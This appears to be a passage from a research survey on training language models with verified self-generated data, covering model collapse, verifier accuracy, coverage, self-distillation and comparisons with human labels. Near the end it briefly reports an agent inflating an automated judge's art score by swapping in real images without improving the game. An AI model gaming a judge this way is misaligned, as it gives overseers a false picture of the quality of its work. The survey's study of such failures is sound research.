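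Developers also need some verdicts from a source outside the training loop. The AutoPyVerifier results show how much labelled errors can improve checks that a model wrote alone. An audit for shared mistakes can be small because such mistakes repeat. If one mistake appears in 10% of the accepted outputs, a random sample of 30 outputs has a 96% chance of including it.

During training, developers should track real accuracy alongside the verifier's score. Wu and Raghunathan found that the scores an untrained checker gave kept rising over rounds of revision while accuracy stayed flat. In the majority-vote experiment, the reward peaked after the model had stopped solving problems. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and found that stopping training when accuracy on those problems peaked kept nearly all of the improvement on the other test sets. A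 held-out set that small can detect a general collapse, but a single shared mistake could spread without changing the average accuracy, so it also helps to record which wrong answers become more common.

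## What happens when the process is repeated for many rounds?

If developers repeatedly train a model on its own outputs without a filter, the outputs gradually become less varied. If they filter every round with the same verifier, the model moves toward whatever that verifier accepts. The model can improve a lot or get worse, depending on how accurate the verifier is and how good the model was to begin with.

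### Repeated training without a filter

Suppose a model solves a problem with a common method 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. Developers draw 100 samples, keep all of them, and train a new model that reproduces their proportions exactly. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the samples uses the rare method. In that case, the new model never uses it, and no later round can bring it back. If the rare method appears, its share may rise to 2% or 3% by luck, but it can still disappear in the next round.

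The rare method's share stays at 1% on average, which fits the earlier point that training on unfiltered samples should change nothing on average. But random changes in the share carry over from each round to the next, so they accumulate. Eventually only one method is left, and 99% of the time it is the common one. With n samples per round, the chance that two outputs use different methods is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. For n = 100, it halves about every 69 rounds.

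Shumailov and colleagues named this kind of decline model collapse and described it in *Nature* in 2024. Model collapse caused concern because text written by models was spreading online and would end up in later training sets. People often recommended keeping generated data out of training altogether. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) argued for filtering it instead.

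### How good the filter must be

Their theory covers a simple case in which a generator labels examples as belonging to one of two classes, and a new linear classifier learns from the labels that pass a filter. Let w be the share of labels that are wrong. With unlimited data, the new classifier becomes perfect if

w < 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

and gets everything wrong if w is above that limit. The condition is the same as (1 − w) · TPR > w · FPR, which means that more than half of the accepted labels must be correct. Without a filter, the generator can be wrong up to 50% of the time. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, it can be wrong up to 95% of the time.

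The switch is this sharp because a linear classifier with unlimited data can average out the errors and learn the majority label. A language model that imitates its training data will reproduce the errors about as often as they occur in that data. The rule is therefore a better guide to a model's single most likely answer than to its pass rate. It also treats wrong labels as random noise, while real models make systematic mistakes.

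Feng and colleagues tested the rule on a small transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. After training on 200,000 solved examples, it came within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. The model often produced a good answer but rated a worse one as more likely. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%.

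The researchers then used this model to generate up to 10 million examples and trained new models on them from scratch. The verifier accepted every prediction within 1% of the truth and a chosen share of the others. With no filtering, even 10 million examples produced a model worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new models overtook the generator when the limit in the formula was about 65%, which means the verifier accepted 54% of wrong predictions. The theory predicted a turning point near the generator's error rate of about 80%, so it was too pessimistic here.

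A second experiment used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries. The model then wrote summaries for all the articles. Training on the eighth of these that shared the most words with the human summaries gave a better model than training on every human summary. The test also measured shared words, so this result may overstate the improvement in quality.

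Feng and colleagues also tried filters that didn't use the human summaries. Training on the summaries that Llama-2 itself rated most likely produced a model better than the generator. Selecting summaries with a fine-tuned Llama-3 worked no better than selecting them at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries. They suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn from, and that the extra articles brought in new information. All these experiments ran for a single round, so they can't show whether the gains last over many rounds.

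### Converging on the verifier's answer

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens over many rounds in a linear model, y = x · θ* + noise, where θ* is the true set of parameters. A first estimate comes from a small set of real measurements. In each round, the current estimate generates new data, a verifier filters them, and a new estimate is fitted to the accepted data alone. The verifier has its own idea of the right parameters, θ_c, and accepts a data point if

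|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier never reveals θ_c, but its yes-or-no verdicts still move the estimate toward θ_c because accepted points lie closer to the verifier's predictions than rejected ones do.

As a toy example, suppose the estimate is a single number whose true value is 10. The verifier's centre is 9, the first estimate is 12, and each round halves the estimate's distance to the centre.

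| Round | Estimate | Distance to the verifier's centre | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Limit | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rounds cut the error by seven eighths. By then the estimate has passed the true value, and every further round increases the error, though the final error is only half the original. A model that starts at 10.2 would not benefit, since one round would take it to 9.6 and double its error.

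In practice the first estimate is off by a random amount, and filtering reduces this randomness at the cost of adding the verifier's bias. Let b be the distance from the verifier's centre to the truth, n the number of real measurements, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and ρ the factor by which each round shrinks the distance to the centre. With plenty of generated data and small errors, the results of Yi and colleagues imply that after k rounds the mean squared error is roughly

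(1 − ρᵏ)² · b² + ρ²ᵏ · σ²/n

The first term is the bias inherited from the verifier, and the second is what remains of the original random error. A verifier that accepts values within about 1.4σ of its centre has a ρ of one half. With 100 real measurements, the first estimate has a standard error of 0.1σ. One round then helps if the verifier's bias is below about 0.17σ, but unlimited rounds help only if the bias is below 0.1σ. Between these values, the first round improves the estimate and later rounds eventually undo the improvement. So a verifier has to be about as accurate as the original data to help at all, and more accurate than that to be safe for many rounds.

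Making the verifier stricter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the estimate converges to. Even with a perfect verifier, training takes several rounds, however much data each round generates, because each round removes only part of the error. The number of accepted samples also has to grow from round to round, or some random error will remain. If a verifier rejects only values that are too high, it has no centre, and the estimate drifts lower without limit.

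### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested these predictions on a model that generates images of handwritten digits. It started with only 500 real images. The strongest verifier had learned from 60,000 real images, and in each round it kept the 10% of generated images that looked most realistic for each digit. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered model scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality fell severely. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the model stopped improving early or got worse.

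By a different measure, training should have stopped much sooner. The negative evidence lower bound, which measures how well the model accounts for real images it wasn't trained on, improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images (lower is again better). The images kept looking sharper during this time. The verifier checked only realism and probably rejected unusual but valid digits too often, so the model was losing variety that the other score didn't penalise as much.

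When the generator began with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved on the starting model. This matches the toy case that starts at 10.2.

For summarization, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on an eighth of a news dataset. They ran 15 rounds, each time keeping the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human ones. The score rose over the first rounds and then levelled off, while the score of an unfiltered version fluctuated around its starting value. In both experiments, the verifier used human-made data that the generator had not trained on. The gains are therefore evidence that a filter can pass on outside knowledge, but they provide little evidence about a model that checks itself.

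### When a perfect verifier is too strict

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a linear model with a verifier that accepts any answer within a distance δ of the truth. They showed that a smaller δ doesn't always help, and that some randomness in the generated answers is useful.

Suppose a model predicts 12 on a problem whose answer is 10, and the verifier accepts answers within 0.5. If the model's answers hardly vary, none of them passes. The training data then comes only from problems the model already gets right, so it learns almost nothing. If its answers vary with a standard deviation of 2, some land near 10 by chance, and training on them corrects the mistake.

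When δ is small compared with the standard deviation σ of the generated noise, and the model updates all its parameters, the squared error inherited from the original model is multiplied by a factor on the order of (δ/σ)⁴, so halving δ makes it about 16 times smaller. Too much noise is harmful because fewer answers pass and the accepted ones add their own random error. Over many rounds, the initial error shrinks geometrically if δ is small enough.

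The result changes if training updates only some of the parameters, as many fine-tuning methods do to save compute. Errors in the frozen parameters then act as extra noise in the accepted data, and a very strict verifier leaves too few samples to average it out, so the total error first falls and then rises as the verifier becomes stricter. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to sampling temperature, but a linear model is not a sound basis for choosing a temperature setting. In practice, it helps to check which problems supply the accepted data, since a dataset can be accurate and still cover only problems the model could already solve.

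### New ability or more reliable ability

A rising pass rate may mean that training taught the model to solve new problems, or that it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. The usual test compares coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in k samples, before and after training. If the trained model has higher coverage at k = 1 but the original matches or exceeds it at large k, training mostly made existing ability more reliable.

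Suppose a model has a pass rate of 5% on each of 100 problems. After training, it has a pass rate of 60% on 80 of them and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 48%. But with 64 samples per problem, the original model would solve about 96 problems, while the trained model would solve only 80.

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) found this kind of crossover in a real model. Qwen3-4B had to write short programs that transform text, such as names or dates, after seeing two examples of what each program should do. An interpreter ran each program on hidden examples, so the check was exact and took almost no compute. In each round, the current model attempted fresh tasks, and the next model trained only on its correct programs. The harder test set used programs with up to four parts, one more than the starting model had trained on.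 The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one run.

| Test set and model | Most likely answer | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, at the start | 25.5 | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| Easier, after two rounds | 38.0 | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder, at the start | 22.5 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| Harder, after two rounds | 33.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The starting model outperformed the trained models with 64 samples in all four training runs, on both test sets. Averaged over the four runs, coverage with eight samples on the easier set rose by 7.2 points in the first round but only 1.9 in the second.

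The trained model's coverage at 64 samples fell even as the number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05. A varied training set therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs will be varied, and looking at the training data would not have revealed the loss of coverage.

The exact check is a strength of this design, because a wrong program rarely passes by luck. The design's main limits are that it used only two rounds, one small model and 64 samples. Strozzi trained each model only on the latest round's data to make any collapse easy to see, but this may have increased the narrowing. He also notes that a verifier that only accepts or rejects gives the model no reason to explore, so a different training method might behave differently.

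### What self-generated labels leave out

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared a model's own verdicts with correct ones. The model, Gemma 3 4B, had to work out which people in a logic puzzle always tell the truth and which always lie. It wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers then trained it to prefer solutions it had mostly judged correct over those it had mostly judged wrong. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

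| Training | Accuracy (%) | Coverage with 32 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 78.0 |
| One round, own verdicts | 40.7 | 77.4 |
| Two rounds, own verdicts | 43.3 | 78.2 |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 44.1 | 78.8 |
| One round, correct verdicts | 46.6 | – |
| One round of own verdicts, then one of correct verdicts | 53.2 | – |

Three rounds of self-judging achieved less than one round with correct verdicts. But in a related experiment that moved on to puzzles with four or five people, the model reached 53.3% when the second round used correct verdicts, whether the first round had used correct verdicts or the model's own. This suggests that developers with few labels should save them for later rounds and harder problems. Model size also matters. When Gemma 3 12B could revise its solutions after criticizing them, it reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct verdicts.

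The first round may have helped so much partly because it also made the model a better judge of solutions. On a balanced sample of 100 solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model judged 55% correctly before training and 72% afterwards.

Qi and colleagues take the flat coverage as a sign that training sharpened existing ability. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the puzzles are easy to guess. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. Averaged over all puzzle sizes, random guessing would reach about 60% coverage. The researchers also don't report coverage for the models trained on correct verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether the model's own verdicts or the training method limited coverage.

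### Cases where coverage rises

By contrast, coverage rose over the three rounds of Zhou and colleagues' game experiment, but by only four briefs, and the original model might have succeeded on those with more attempts.

Longer reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence, though Strozzi describes two 2025 studies that disagree. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy at small k, but that the original models overtook the trained ones at large k across several model families. The ProRL study, which trained for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks and limited how far the model could drift at once, reported higher coverage at every k, including on problems that the original model never solved. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) calls the question still debated and cites synthetic experiments in which trained models combined skills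 in ways they had not seen.

Strozzi objects that "never solved" may only mean that the model made too few attempts. In his own experiment, some types of task had no successes in samples of three to five tasks, but larger samples showed success rates between 5% and 38%. The objection is fair for small samples but gets weaker as the number of failed attempts grows. If a model fails a problem 10,000 times and then solves it regularly after training, it matters little in practice whether the original pass rate was zero or one in a million.

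The result of a coverage test also depends on the prompt. On the iris task, Llama-2-7B never succeeded with its plain prompt at first. It succeeded with that prompt only after Soylu and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers it had found with a better prompt. A test that used only the plain prompt could count this as a new ability, even though the original model often succeeded with the better prompt. A fair comparison should give the original model the same search prompts and hints that produced the training data.

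Whether the model can gain new abilities also depends on what enters the loop from outside. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), Qwen3-4B wrote Lua programs and predicted what each would print. When it got a prediction wrong at least once in four attempts, the researchers trained it on the interpreter's output. This roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam. The training set included problems the model never solved, which a filter on its own answers would have left out. The method therefore goes beyond training on the model's own verified outputs, but it needs no people or stronger model and suits any task where running a program gives the answer.

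### Safeguards across rounds

Continuing to include real data limits how far a verifier's bias can shift the model. Yi and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing in real data, or adding new data to the old instead of replacing it, prevented collapse. In the toy illustration, suppose each new estimate is the average of the filtered estimate and fresh measurements that average 10. The estimate would settle at about 9.67, with an error of 0.33 instead of 1. If the developers reused the original measurements, which averaged 12, it would settle at 11. Fresh, correct data is more useful than old data because old data limits the effect of the verifier's errors but reintroduces its own.

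Many methods also retrain from the original model in every round, as *STaR* and the game experiment did. Only the dataset carries over, so damage to the parameters can't build up. Developers who later discover bad examples can delete them and train again. But retraining from the original model doesn't protect against a biased verifier. In the linear model, every round fits a new estimate from scratch, and the estimates still converge on the verifier's centre because the data carry its bias forward.

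Adding new problems keeps the model from running out of things to learn. *The Frontier Must Grow* added programs that the latest model got wrong and doubled the number of additions each time, so the pool went from 300 to 900 to 2,100. New problems alone may not preserve coverage, since Strozzi used new tasks in every round and coverage at 64 samples still fell. That loss matters because the next round depends on finding rare correct answers. The starting model solved more tasks than the latest one when given many attempts, so his results suggest drawing some samples from each. He also cites Dang and colleagues, who reduced the loss of coverage by averaging a trained model's weights with earlier ones.

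Finally, developers need to decide when to stop. In the toy illustration, the best time is after the second round, although the verifier's acceptance rate would keep rising after that. The decision should be based on performance on held-out problems whose answers don't come from the verifier. Shafayat and colleagues could have used such problems to stop majority-vote training before it collapsed. One measure may not be enough, since sharper images in the digit experiment hid a loss elsewhere. For language models, it makes sense to track coverage at a large k alongside pass@1, and to use a separate test set for the final score.

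## How does this data differ from data labelled by people?

When people label data, they ordinarily write the outputs that the model imitates. With verified self-generated data, the model writes the outputs and human judgement goes into the verifier, where one decision can affect thousands of examples. People still supply most of the questions, answer keys and tests behind the training data, and usually the held-out answers that developers use to decide when to stop training.

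| | Human-written outputs | Verified model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of correctness | The writer's knowledge and care | An answer key, test suite or other check |
| Typical errors | Slips, and disagreement between writers | Whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, often repeated |
| Range of problems | Anything the writers can solve | Only problems the model sometimes solves |
| Style | Often brief, and unfamiliar to the model | The model's own, including its habits |
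| Variety | Usually one solution per problem, from many writers | Many solutions per problem, all from one model |
| Cost | Rises with the skill and time a task needs | Rises as the pass rate falls |
| Traceability | Developers can ask the writer to explain a choice | Developers can store the prompt and verdict, and rerun the check |

### What people still supply

The source of the instructions matters even when a model writes every response. *Magpie* is a family of datasets in which models write both the instructions and the responses. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with datasets that pair model-written responses with instructions from real users. In all three comparisons between datasets of equal size, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, after training on the human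 instructions. The gap ranged from 0.14 points (6.54 against 6.40) to 0.68 (6.50 against 5.82), so other differences between the datasets probably matter too.

Writing questions by hand is slow, though. *AirQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about AI research papers, reports that a person takes 20 minutes to write each example and an automatic pipeline takes 20 seconds. Training on 400 human examples raised a model's average score from 15.2% to 20.0%, and training on 1,000 automatic ones raised it to 19.7%. Each human example was therefore worth about two and a half automatic ones but took 60 times as long to produce. Another model supplied the worked attempts in both cases, so this comparison covers only the questions.

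People can produce more training data per hour by writing checks than by writing solutions. If each solution took 20 minutes, ten hours of work would produce 30 training examples. If a test suite took equally long to write, the same ten hours would produce 30 suites, which could filter any number of the model's attempts in every later round.

### Self-generated and human-written solutions compared

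In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Singh and colleagues used a version of the loop called ReST-EM to train Google's PaLM 2 models. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems in APPS. The researchers kept at most ten correct outputs per problem and retrained the original model in every round. The largest model improved its test accuracy by 6.34 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS, and did substantially better than a copy trained on human-written solutions.

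That comparison gave the model's data an advantage, because most problems had only one human solution. The researchers therefore ran a matched test on the roughly 5,000 MATH questions with at least one correct model solution. They trained one copy of the model on one human solution per question, and another on one randomly chosen model solution per question. The model solutions still gave better results. The full method, which used more solutions and three rounds, did better again.

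The matched test leaves out about a third of the problems, the ones where the model could have learned the most from a human solution. The test is good evidence that a model's own solutions make better training text for problems it can already solve, but it doesn't test whether they can replace human solutions to the rest.

The smaller PaLM 2-S also improved more when trained on one solution per question from the larger PaLM 2-L than when trained on the human-written solutions, even though PaLM 2-L's solutions covered fewer questions. Some of the advantage of model-written solutions may therefore come from a writing style that related models share, such as spelling out more steps.

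In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap, but their comparison has a serious confound. They had small models retry failed problems, then trained the models on the corrections that passed a check. In a control experiment with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, they replaced the corrections with the datasets' reference solutions to the same problems. The average change in accuracy across the training task, related problems and general knowledge was 11.56 points lower with the reference solutions.

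The reference solutions were only 41% to 61% as long as the models' own, and the models that trained on them wrote shorter outputs. On code, the share of Llama's programs with syntax errors rose from 1.7% to 18.6%. The training was also extreme, with only two problems and 400 examples per update. Dutta and colleagues warn against concluding that correct reference solutions are inherently worse. Self-generated solutions didn't help much either. In the main experiment, these two models gained an average of 0.02 points after one update, and after a second they were 1.76 points below where they started.

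### Why a model's own text is easier to learn from

Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions work better because they are closer to what the model would write anyway. This could matter because the training loss pushes harder on less probable tokens. A model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the next token in the training text has probability p, the loss pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%.

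A human solution contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as unusual notation or a skipped step. Much of the training therefore teaches the model to copy the writer's style. This training can also change the model's behaviour on other tasks.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section measures how far each kind of data is from the model's own distribution. With a perfect verifier, a pass rate of 2%, and the same prompt for generation and training, the divergence is 5.6 bits per solution for accepted outputs. For human solutions, it would be 200 bits if they were 200 tokens long and differed from the model's predictions by an average of one bit per token. Outputs found with a search prompt usually lie in between, because the model wrote them but might rarely have done so under the default prompt.

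Developers can also keep a human solution and change only its wording. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) studies this option alongside fully self-generated answers. In both cases, the training text is more predictable to the model.

### Does familiar text prevent forgetting?

Fine-tuning on outside text can damage unrelated abilities. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies that found losses in reasoning, reading comprehension and following instructions. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this damage when a model learns from outside demonstrations. They used on-policy context distillation, showing the teacher a demonstration of a good response to each question.

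The method has no verifier, so correctness comes from the demonstrations. On a task about choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration in its prompt and all of them with one. The prompted model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the demonstrations.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The new facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen.

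| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning on outside answers | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, direct questions | 0 | 80 | 89 |
| New facts, indirect questions | 0 | 80 | 98 |
| Medical reasoning, Olmo-3-7B-Think | 31.2 | 23.5 | 43.7 |

The medical answers contained no reasoning, and fine-tuning on them shortened Olmo's outputs by almost a third, while self-distillation shortened them by only 9%. When Qwen learned three tasks in a row, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation but lost much of them with ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation and did not prevent all forgetting. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning.

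The demonstrations improved accuracy as well as providing a familiar style. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) reports an ablation from the same work in which accuracy on the new facts was 89% when the teacher was given the article and a worked answer, and 75% with the article alone.

Later studies found much less protection against forgetting. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested SDPO, a related method in which the teacher sees one of the model's own successful attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects and tested it on the other four. After training on biology, chemistry, physics or materials science, its accuracy on the other subjects fell by 7 to 17 points. After training on tool use, it rose by about one point. With GRPO, the changes ranged from −2.1 to +1.6 points.

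Their coding results are also worse than earlier reports suggested. The original tests of SDPO reused the training problems with extra test cases. On new problems, SDPO lowered the accuracy of three models by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

In SDPO, the student writes all the text it trains on, so training on familiar text can't be enough to prevent forgetting. The teacher sets the target probabilities, which can be far from the student's even on text the student wrote. In a similar experiment, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking's benchmark score fell from 75.4% to 65.8% while its outputs nearly doubled in length. The results of Shenfeld and colleagues may depend on good demonstrations and the choice of models and settings.

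The evidence on ordinary filtered fine-tuning is also mixed. Singh and colleagues found no major losses on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks. They also found that performance on a different coding benchmark held up much better when each round of training started from the original model rather than the latest version.

In Dutta and colleagues' experiments, training mostly hurt the skills it was meant to improve. A second update lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 6.5 points on the training task and 3.9 points on related problems, but left its general knowledge unchanged. Developers who tested only for lost knowledge would have missed these declines. Some of the drop in accuracy came from answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read, which became more than twice as common on mathematics problems.

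### Better code from unverified samples

A model tends to assign high probability to its own text, whether or not the text is correct. Researchers can separate the effect of this familiarity from the effect of correctness by training on unchecked samples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this at Apple in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had each model write one program for each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, removed empty outputs and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on its remaining programs without testing them.

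On the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, this training raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score from 42.4% to 55.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the gain did not reduce the variety of its answers. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. The researchers explored sampling settings on the same benchmark, which could make the results somewhat optimistic, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct also gained 8.5 points on an older set of 374 problems.

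This is consistent with the earlier point that training on unfiltered samples should on average change nothing, because that point applies to samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. Zhang and colleagues altered the probabilities in two ways. They raised the temperature T to 1.6, which brings the probabilities closer together by replacing each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. They then narrowed the choices to the 20 most likely tokens, and from these to the smallest set with at least 80% of the probability.

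The effect depends on the position in the program. Zhang and colleagues call a position a lock if only one next token is sensible, and a fork if several are. A comparison with a specific number is a lock, while the start of a function, where the program could use a loop or recursion, is a fork. Their settings give the following probabilities at two invented positions.

| Position | Original model | Training data |
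|---|---|---|
| Lock | Correct token 98%, ten wrong tokens 0.2% each | Correct token 100% |
| Fork | Good tokens 45%, 25%, 15% and 10%, ten bad tokens 0.5% each | Good tokens 39%, 27%, 19% and 15% |

The training data contains no mistakes at points where only one continuation is correct, and it gives the less common approaches more weight at points where several would work. Without training, a low temperature helps prevent those mistakes but makes the model choose the same approach almost every time. A high temperature gives more variety but also causes more mistakes.

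The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model that copied the training probabilities exactly would behave like the original model at temperature 1.6 with the same truncation. Yet no temperature the researchers tried raised the original model above 43.5%. They argue that truncating a second time, when the trained model answers questions, preserves a combination of tokens that no single setting could. In a small simulation with one fork and three locks per path, the best success rate rose from 8.3% before training to 13.8% after. This supports the argument but doesn't show that the mechanism accounts for the full 12.9 points.

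Another experiment suggests that correct programs were not the main cause of the gain. The researchers raised the temperature to 2.0 and removed the truncation, which left about 62% of the outputs with no usable code. Training on these outputs still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score to 48.1%, as long as the researchers truncated its sampling during testing.

Other work also finds some benefit without a check on correctness. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model gained 1.77 points by learning from a frozen copy of itself at a temperature of 0.8. It gained 6.94 points when the teacher was an improved version of itself, so altering the probabilities explained at most about a quarter of that gain. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) reports that teachers can learn from incorrect expert solutions in their prompts,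 but the expert sometimes solved the same problems, so many of these solutions were probably nearly right. Adhinarta and colleagues found that a reference solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities in a similar method, which may be why the correctness of the expert solutions mattered so little.

Simple self-distillation had side effects in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, because the model often answered mathematics questions with code. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a test of shell scripts fell from 47.5% to 31.7%. The scores of the two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models changed by about two points or less on most of these outside tests.

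### Why unfiltered code hurt in another study

When Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on unfiltered code, its score fell from 45.1% to 43.0% on LiveCodeBench v5 and from 37.5% to 36.4% on v6. They used the same general method as Zhang and colleagues, but almost every setting was different.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Lee and Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 0.8 |
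| Truncation | 20 tokens, 80% of the probability | 95% of the probability |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Training steps | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Examples per step | 32 | 64 |
| Change on LiveCodeBench v6, in points | +7.5 | −1.1 |

A temperature below 1 makes likely choices more likely, the opposite of a temperature above 1. At the invented fork, Lee and Liang's settings would raise the favourite approach from 45% to 53% and lower the rarest good one from 10% to 8%. Training on such samples makes the model repeat its usual approach, including when that approach is wrong. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also used 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 3.5 points, although they truncated its choices more tightly.

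Repetition may matter more. Lee and Liang had 9,168 coding questions. With one solution per question, 4,000 steps would go through the data about 28 times, compared with about eight in Apple's experiment, and their learning rate was four times Apple's. By the same calculation, the model would make about ten passes through their science questions and five through their mathematics questions, and unfiltered data helped in both subjects. This pattern fits the model overlearning a small set of flawed programs. But Lee and Liang chose the best checkpoint on a validation set, so the final model may have trained for fewer passes.

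The drops are also small enough that a different training run might not reproduce them. It would help to train one model with both sets of settings, with and without a test suite to filter the programs. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether filtering would improve their result.

Reshaping a model's probabilities and selecting correct outputs are probably separate sources of improvement, and developers can use both. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on programs that all failed at least one test, its coverage with eight samples fell by 3.2 points. Training on the same number of correct programs raised pass@1 by 5.2 points and coverage by 3.3. Lee and Liang's filter also turned a decline on code into a gain.

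### Different kinds of error

People make careless mistakes, and they disagree about unclear cases. If three people label an item and each has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Running the same test suite three times removes no errors, because each run repeats them. People can also share mistakes, especially when their instructions are ambiguous, but a second person might notice them.

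A wrong human answer also harms the two kinds of data differently. A model trained directly on a wrong solution learns the mistake. If the wrong answer is only used to check the model's samples, the problem usually drops out of the training data. A flaw in a general checking rule is worse, because it lets through the same mistake on every problem. For example, the launch check for video games never tested whether a game followed its brief.

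Self-generated data can leave out a whole type of problem even when every accepted program is correct, and such omissions are harder to notice than errors. Zhou and colleagues sampled eight programs for each of 1,500 problems, and only 527 problems had one that passed every test. The other 65% contributed no self-generated data, although the people who wrote the dataset had solved them.

Verified data is easier to repair than data labelled by people, if developers also keep the rejected outputs. They can correct a bad test and check every stored output again. If they find a flaw in the instructions for human labellers, they usually have to pay for new labels. Even with good records, though, developers can miss some problems in verified data, because a search prompt can leave traits in the outputs that nobody can see in the text.

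### Tasks that still need human labels

Human labels are still needed when the goal is to satisfy people and no program can measure that. A test can check whether a game starts, but not whether it is fun or looks good. A model can judge appearance, but it may reward the wrong features. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent could raise a judge's art score to 1.8 times its original value by replacing plain coloured shapes with real images, without changing the game's code. Even randomly chosen images raised the score. Developers need human ratings to check whether such a judge agrees with players. Where people can reasonably disagree, such as about whether a reply is rude, several labels per item are more informative than a single correct answer.

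People or other outside sources also have to supply what the model can't produce. Sampling could not have given Qwen2.5 reliable facts about disasters that happened after its training. For problems with a pass rate near zero, a human solution may be the only correct one available. Developers can use that solution as a hint or show it to a teacher copy of the model, rather than training the model to imitate it. This works less well when the model needs to respond very differently. Shenfeld and colleagues struggled to get a model that answered directly to write out its reasoning, because their method keeps the student close to its existing behaviour. Direct training on outside examples may be better in such cases, even if it causes more forgetting.
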